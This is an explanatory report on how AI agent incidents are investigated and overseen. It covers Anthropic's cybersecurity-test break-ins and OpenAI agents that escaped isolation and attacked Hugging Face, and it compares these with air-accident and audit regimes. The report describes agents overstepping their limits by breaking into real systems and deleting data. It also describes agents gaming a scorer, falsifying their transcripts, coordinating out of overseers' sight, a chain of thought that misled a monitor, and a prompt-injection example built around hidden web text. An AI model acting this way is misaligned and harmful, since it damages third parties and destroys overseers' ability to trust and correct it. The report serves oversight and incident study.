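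Finally, the investigator needs the exact model version and settings to try to reproduce the failure. One rerun is rarely enough, because models choose their words partly at random. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ten reruns would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.79¹⁰) of reproducing a failure that common at least once. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would take about 300 reruns for a 95% chance.

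### Short-lived, private and altered records

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months.

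In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into real systems in January. It still had the records because they came from its own tests. Under a 30-day or even a six-month storage limit, it would have deleted them before August. Longer storage puts customers' privacy at more risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest it mainly where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

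Private records can also prevent outsiders from finding an incident's cause. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to detect that the instructions were hostile or had detected this and followed them anyway. Without the logs, nobody outside Microsoft could judge whether the fix addressed the right fault.

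A developer can also destroy evidence by repairing the system. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later study of an incident's causes. This rule conflicts less with safety than it would for a physical machine, because a developer can save a copy of the faulty version and switch off the original at once.

Agents sometimes alter their own working record too, because the software replaces earlier material with a summary when a task runs long. This step, called compaction, happened twice in the longest of Anthropic's break-ins. Researchers later questioned the model at different points in the record, and its answers about whether it might be harming real systems changed abruptly after the second compaction. An investigator with only the summaries would have missed what led up to that change.

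A developer could guard against deliberate changes to its logs by sending an outside body a daily fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents. It could later confirm that the logs were the originals, but not that the developer had recorded everything.

### One failure and its causes

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a cheap hotel. The agent can browse the web and read and send her email. One hotel's page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to find the user's recent invoices and email them to a certain address. The agent follows the instructions. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.

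Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such a failure into three groups. **System factors** are choices in the agent's design and training that stay the same whatever the task. In this case, the scaffolding may have passed the page to the model without marking it as third-party text, or the training may not have taught the model to prioritize the user's instructions over those on a web page.

**Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the available information. The page was hostile, and the agent had access to email, which it did not need to search for hotels.

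**Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent took in information, understood it, made a decision or carried it out. The agent may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, which is a failure of understanding. Or it may have recognized that the text came from a stranger and obeyed it anyway, which is a failure of decision-making. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to generate hypotheses and do not claim that agents think as people do.

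Each possible cause has its own test and remedy:

| Possible cause | How to test for it | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked web text (system) | Rerun with the page marked as untrusted | Mark and filter outside text; train the model to give the user priority | Developer |
| Hostile page (contextual) | Rerun with the hidden text deleted | Block the page and warn others | Developer, browser makers |
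| Unneeded email access (contextual) | Rerun without the email tool | Remove the tool, or ask the user to approve messages to new addresses | Business that runs the agent, user |
| Mistaking the text for a request (cognitive) | Look for this in the chain of thought, then vary the wording | Train on documents that contain false commands | Developer |
| Obeying a known stranger (cognitive) | Look for a remark that the text is not the user's | Train the model to stop and ask; check outgoing data separately | Developer |

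Suppose investigators run each version 100 times. The agent sends the invoices in 60 runs of the original, in 12 when the page carries a warning, and in none when they delete the hidden text or remove the email tool. These figures can't be used to divide the blame between the hidden text and the email tool, because both were necessary for the leak. Removing the email tool is the more practical fix, since a business can do it the same day and nobody can remove every hostile page from the web.

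The cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but they come from the system and its context, so an investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood" has not found a root cause. The framework also covers the company behind the agent only briefly. An investigator should find out who approved a hotel-booking agent's access to email and whether anyone objected, as the NTSB did with the helicopter route near Washington. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to keep such records, including approvals, design changes and how staff escalated concerns.

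### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-out. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months and found it only after OpenAI's disclosure. A separate case from January came to light in August.

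All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company, in which Claude had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company had left the connection open.

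In the worst case, Mythos 5 planted a malicious program in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, after spending much of the run trying to open an account there. Fifteen outside systems, all probably security companies' scanners, installed the program. One leaked its password, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the program within an hour.

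Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, attributed the incidents to two faults in the models' behaviour as well as weak operational security. On 9 September, Anthropic detailed the two faults. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they had pursued the task even when it could cause harm. The company admitted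 that it should not have made "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

The new diagnosis changes what the developer has to fix. If the tests had merely been set up badly, closing the internet connection would be enough. If the model also discounts signs that it is doing real damage, the same fault could cause harm in other settings, so the developer has to change the training too.

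### Why written reasoning is incomplete evidence

Mythos 5's chain of thought, read on its own, describes an honest mistake. Anthropic tested that interpretation in several ways. In one test, it showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run without the surrounding record, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly concluded that the system was real in response to only about 1% of them.

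Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, with stronger signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took the harmful step in about 45% of runs, much as before. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, the attacks should have become less common.

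When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the program by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. The model's recent actions seem to have influenced it more than earlier instructions did, though its written reasons did not show this.

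Asking a model to explain itself is not a reliable alternative. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers told it the answer was private. The reruns have weaknesses too. Researchers cannot recreate the internet as it was, so another Claude model invented the responses in the longer reruns. AI models also classified most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all by hand.

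Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, offer limited help with these problems. Ortega noted in 2025 that none could reliably explain why a system produced an output. He would still give government investigators some access to a model's internals, to help them choose which ordinary tests to run. One of Anthropic's tools describes a model's internal state in sentences but can produce false descriptions, and another only scores single words. Together they gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

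Even an accurate description of the model's state during the attack would not explain how it came to reason that way. Anthropic searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The company may still have found a remedy, since the fault became less common in newer models and extra alignment training reduced it in one test.

A model's written reasoning can mislead monitors as well as investigators. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads the chain of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

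### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

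CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the incident. An investigator would want to know how much of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed and how much came after, because slow monitoring and a slow decision to tell the victim need different remedies.

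Under Ezell and colleagues' framework, the clearest cause was contextual. Anthropic had let a model act on live websites with working forms, when copies of the pages would have served much the same purpose. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which addresses the cause more directly.

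None of the laws or bills would clearly have required a report. Nobody was injured, and a false tip falls far short of a catastrophic risk. Moran's near-miss clause partly fits because someone else's spam filter prevented the harm, but it applies only to serious risks to national security or public safety. Yet the case showed that an ordinary test could send false information to the police and that Anthropic might not tell them for months.

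Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases in October, including a group in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but without the names, readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the effects were minimal.

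### What an outsider would have added

Few outsiders could have done what Anthropic did, because it had the exact models, their internal states and enough computing power to rerun the failures many times. An outside investigator would have needed Anthropic's help, much as the NTSB needs Boeing's after a Boeing plane crashes. Anthropic also replaced its first explanation with a less flattering one and published the full Mythos 5 transcript.

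But involving outsiders had already improved the search. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that also had internet access. Staff noticed that batch, which included the January break-in, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage and found no other cases as serious. An outsider could have hidden known incidents among the transcripts to measure how many the search missed.

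An outside investigator would probably also have spent more time on the people involved. Anthropic chose to focus its September assessment on the models. The assessment has much less on who was supposed to confirm that the tests were isolated, what the testing company thought its job was, and why nobody noticed an attack that ran for many hours. Those questions could embarrass managers at both companies. An investigator could also have asked the testing company which other developers used its exercises, and warned those developers.

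The UK institute, by contrast, had its own records of what Mythos 5 did during the institute's tests. It published a report on 4 August, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to disclose the facts. The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. However, the institute was not neutral, because it had deliberately given the model internet access and was partly investigating its own precautions.

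Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. That should allow it to ask most of the questions that Anthropic's own assessment left open. But METR has no subpoena power, so it cannot compel the testing company, or the organisations that Claude broke into, to hand over their own records of the incidents.

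## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

METR had already carried out a shorter inquiry of this kind at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved, and published its own report. Readers can therefore compare OpenAI's account of a serious failure with one by outsiders who saw some of the same evidence.

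### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test what its models could do without them, and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the family that OpenAI released on 9 July, while the tests were running. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. METR and Redwood later estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this research model. The US government had worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out, but there was no reason for a review tied to release to cover the research model, which did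 most of the damage.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training runs. OpenAI sets out the sequence in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training tried to get around their isolation and began leaving each other messages | The messages grew into a shared message board |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed | Agents were still using a message board in late June |
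| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service, and staff found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Agents reached the internet again the next day |
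| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate | It connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents in a test were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. But in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why the messages mattered.

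The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

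### What the investigators were allowed to see

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They published their report on 26 August.

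The outside investigators had seven questions to answer. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

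Much of that evidence came from the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The evidence improved considerably during the inquiry. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most of these came from agents that attacked, so the investigators could not use them to determine how many others used the message board but did not attack Hugging Face. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out the gaps in the evidence, and for the last visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

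To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the set covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is good enough for a general picture, but a few important agents could still be missing.

OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from their report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some background on how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators state that the report notes any other removal important to their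 conclusions.

### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with a task they could not complete. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, though they did not plan it that way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to cheat, found the board and began to help each other.

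Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They held back from using it because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check and the scorer would have accepted their answers.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, although early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. A developer that accepted the early reports would protect the solutions better, which would do little about agents that already have the answers and are looking for a way to get them accepted. Removing the impossible tasks would address the cause more directly, though other tests surely contain some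 too.

The agents also organised themselves. One sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

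That reasoning is also the main evidence for why they did it, so the conclusion about motive is less certain than the conclusion about numbers. Anthropic found in September, by rerunning Mythos 5 under changed conditions, that the model's written reasons were a poor guide to what would make it stop. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the same experiment, which would have been the most useful one, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either.

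### Falsified records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified the record of what they had done. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the method, but they could not rule out subtler cases, because a successful falsification would be hard to detect. At least a fifth of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts.

When the agents reasoned about this, they were almost always thinking about the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a short summary of the full report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In the worst typical case, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' intentions, but a false record meant for the scorer also misleads people who read it.

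These agents had gained some control over the system that recorded them, whereas an aircraft cannot edit its flight recorder. Sending an outside body a daily fingerprint of the logs would not have exposed the false entries, because a fingerprint reveals only later changes and these entries were false from the start. A developer would need to make a second record of an agent's actions from somewhere the agent cannot reach, and investigators would need to compare it with the logs.

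### A suspect reads the evidence

Nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If the average were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 65 working years for all of them.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

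The analysis contained serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Its account of the malicious code change did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first agent may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

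Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but thought they might have missed one. A model from another developer could also have read the transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process confidential material. For now, findings that a simple search can confirm, such as the number of agents on the board, deserve more trust than summaries of what individual agents were doing.

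### What only OpenAI reported

OpenAI's chronology covers much that the outside investigators had agreed to leave aside, including the warnings in May and how OpenAI's staff responded in June and July. OpenAI also reports that agents attacked the company's research infrastructure. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its later training was different.

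The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI had some of its findings validated by the security company CrowdStrike, which it had hired to assist its lawyers. CrowdStrike may have done this well, but it was advising the company under investigation.

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue fell within the period the outsiders could examine, but none of their seven questions covered it. An investigator looking for root causes would have wanted to ask the people on call that day what they had understood, whom they told, and whether they could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI has answered part of this and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

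The agreement also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI confirmed in September that in June its agents had breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI had learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox.

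### The terms beside those of an air accident inquiry

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after a major air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Control of evidence | OpenAI collected the records and chose what to hand over | Investigators take over the wreckage and recorders |
| Scope | Seven questions about 18 days, agreed with OpenAI | Anything that may have contributed, including the regulator's conduct |
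| Time | Six days on site; report after four weeks | Usually 12 to 24 months |
| Power to compel | None | Subpoenas that a court will enforce |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board publishes its findings and the evidence file; companies can correct facts and submit their own views |

The OpenAI inquiry was better only in its speed. The public had an outside account of the agents' behaviour within seven weeks of the attack, while OpenAI and other developers could still use it to change their tests.

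Control of the evidence is probably the greatest difference between this investigation and an NTSB crash investigation. The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence, computing and permission to publish, whereas a manufacturer's engineers work under the NTSB's direction after a crash. An investigator with custody of the research model could have kept a sealed copy and tested it in isolation.

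The lack of a subpoena did less harm than it might have because OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI may have kept inviting the investigators back to avoid a published complaint about missing data. The risk of such a complaint puts pressure on a company that has already agreed to a public report, but a company that expects embarrassing findings can refuse to let investigators in.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

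Johnson objects that developers control the scope, conditions and timing of outside investigations like this one, and that METR and Redwood get only limited access. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the public was learning critical details "piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures.

The investigation depended on the company's consent, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. But they stand by their conclusions, and they called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

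OpenAI also describes the review as independent and says it informed the company's own analysis. The company cited commercial secrecy as its reason for limiting quotations and some other details. The access was generous by industry standards, particularly the access to unredacted reasoning, which developers rarely share.

The report is a serious, independent study of the agents' behaviour, and it states its weaknesses clearly. Its published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is evidence against a cover-up. The terms of the agreement affected which questions the investigators asked more than how they answered them. However, nobody has independently investigated OpenAI's own conduct. Even under a broader agreement, investigators would still have to worry that criticising one company could discourage others from allowing an investigation. The NTSB can criticise Boeing without this worry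 because it doesn't need Boeing's permission to investigate a crash.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what it considered a proper inquiry. It wants developers to keep systematic records of agent misbehavior and to investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

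Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's remedy would work.

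According to The Decoder, researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see how its behaviour changes. This would come closest to proving a cause, but retraining is expensive, and the developer would have to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets.

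At OpenAI, the investigators obtained the transcripts and interviews. They could not run the main model, and their agreement did not cover what in its training had caused its behaviour. Their findings are closer to the factual part of an accident report than to a finding of probable cause. They learned that the agents had begun looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but could not establish why so many were then willing to attack another company. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this.

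METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 other incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or gained permissions they should not have had, while others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents involved more than one company, but they cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because the report includes only cases that somebody noticed and METR heard about.

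METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If each took two months, one team would need more than seven years to investigate 44 incidents, so investigators would have to choose among them. METR suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner, as the one at OpenAI did.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board of this kind for computer security. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reports that President Biden ordered the creation of safety review boards modelled on the NTSB, an idea Senator Mark Warner had supported. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. Its members were senior officials and experts from private companies, who served part time and kept their usual jobs.

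The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate, which worked reasonably well in its best-known case. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers got in, later realised it was wrong, and corrected it only after the board asked repeatedly.

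OpenAI's investigators had no similar mandate to test the company's public statements. But Microsoft was a major supplier to the government whose email the hackers had read, so it had strong reasons to answer the board's questions. A company with fewer government contracts might have refused.

The board's choice of cases was also open to criticism. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through a software supplier, but it examined a flaw in a widely used piece of free software instead. In January 2024, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), on the board's results and the "enduring questions" about it.

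In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board's. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated several US telephone companies, and never published a report on it. Officials could end the board without asking Congress because an executive order had created it, whereas a president would need Congress to agree to abolish the NTSB, which was established by law.

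### Bills for a new board

Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Like the NTSB, it would have five members who serve for five years. The president would choose them, the Senate would have to approve them, and at most three could belong to the same party. According to Johnson, it could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault, and would work separately from regulators and their enforcement actions.

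These terms would remove most of the restrictions that METR and Redwood accepted. The board could investigate without a developer's invitation and examine gaps in the government's oversight. It could also study near misses in which someone narrowly prevented an attack by an agent. OpenAI's alert of 27 June might have qualified if anyone had been required to report it to the board.

The bill's main trigger is narrower, covering attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, and it is debatable whether a website that hosts AI models is critical infrastructure. The breach of the Australian portal would probably not qualify, since the portal was part of a foreign government's systems. A trigger based on what the agent did, such as entering any outside system without permission, would cover both cases.

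A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November, amid a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents in federal use and closer coordination between technology companies and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The bill's support from both parties gives it a better chance of passing than Markey's proposal. Its value after an incident like the one in July would depend heavily on whether the board could demand records from an unwilling developer and investigate a model still under test.

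Congress could also investigate without creating a board. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to look into AI companies over attacks their models carried out during testing, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas and question executives in public, which might reveal why OpenAI let the test continue after 27 June. It would be less suited to reviewing 1,300 transcripts, and engineers who expect hostile questions on television have good reason to say as little as possible.

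## Who appoints, pays and empowers the overseers

METR and Redwood Research were free to criticise OpenAI, but OpenAI had invited them, collected their evidence and controlled much of what they could publish. An overseer's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it can see, what it may publish and what happens after it finds a problem. These questions apply to all three forms of oversight, and a weakness in one area can undermine strengths in the others. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for instance, could see almost everything but did not make the bank act in time.

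Researchers have tested the first two questions, about choice and payment, in a large experiment in India.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, and the report goes to the state's pollution control board. The board recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

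In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tried a different arrangement with the board's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

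Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant complying.

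The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the strongest reason to cut pollution, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than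 10% of cases just above it.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had an effect of their own, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and produce benefits of $7,300.

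### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest applies to AI oversight. Duflo and colleagues believed that it existed in every market for outside audits, and in every such market they knew of, the company being audited hired the auditor. The EU's Code of Practice likewise lets developers appoint their own evaluators. Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying and rotating auditors achieves little if the company still chooses and pays them.

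Rechecking may work even better for AI than for factories, because a saved copy of a model stays the same, while a factory's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a recheck. If each finding in an audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents ten findings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them rechecked.

The measurements are harder to transfer to AI. Pollution has agreed units and a legal limit, but no instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The US and UK institutes, both acting in good faith, ranked the same Claude model differently in 2024. Paying auditors for accuracy could work for plain facts, such as the share of agent traffic that a company monitors, but would be risky for matters of judgement, because an auditor might report whatever it expected the rechecker to say.

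Random assignment would also be awkward with so few evaluators. The Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, and one firm could do much the same work as another. In AI, an evaluator that specialises in deception cannot easily replace one that specialises in biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier developer would.

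The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator willing to punish the worst plants. More honest audits of AI developers would still inform customers and the public, but without penalties they might not change much inside the companies.

### From queries to staff interviews

An outsider with an ordinary account can send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for a useful audit, because anyone can repeat the questions, the method works on any kind of model, and it creates fewer risks than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need access to the model's internals and information about how the developer built and tested it. Both claims can be true, because the minimum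 access for a useful audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

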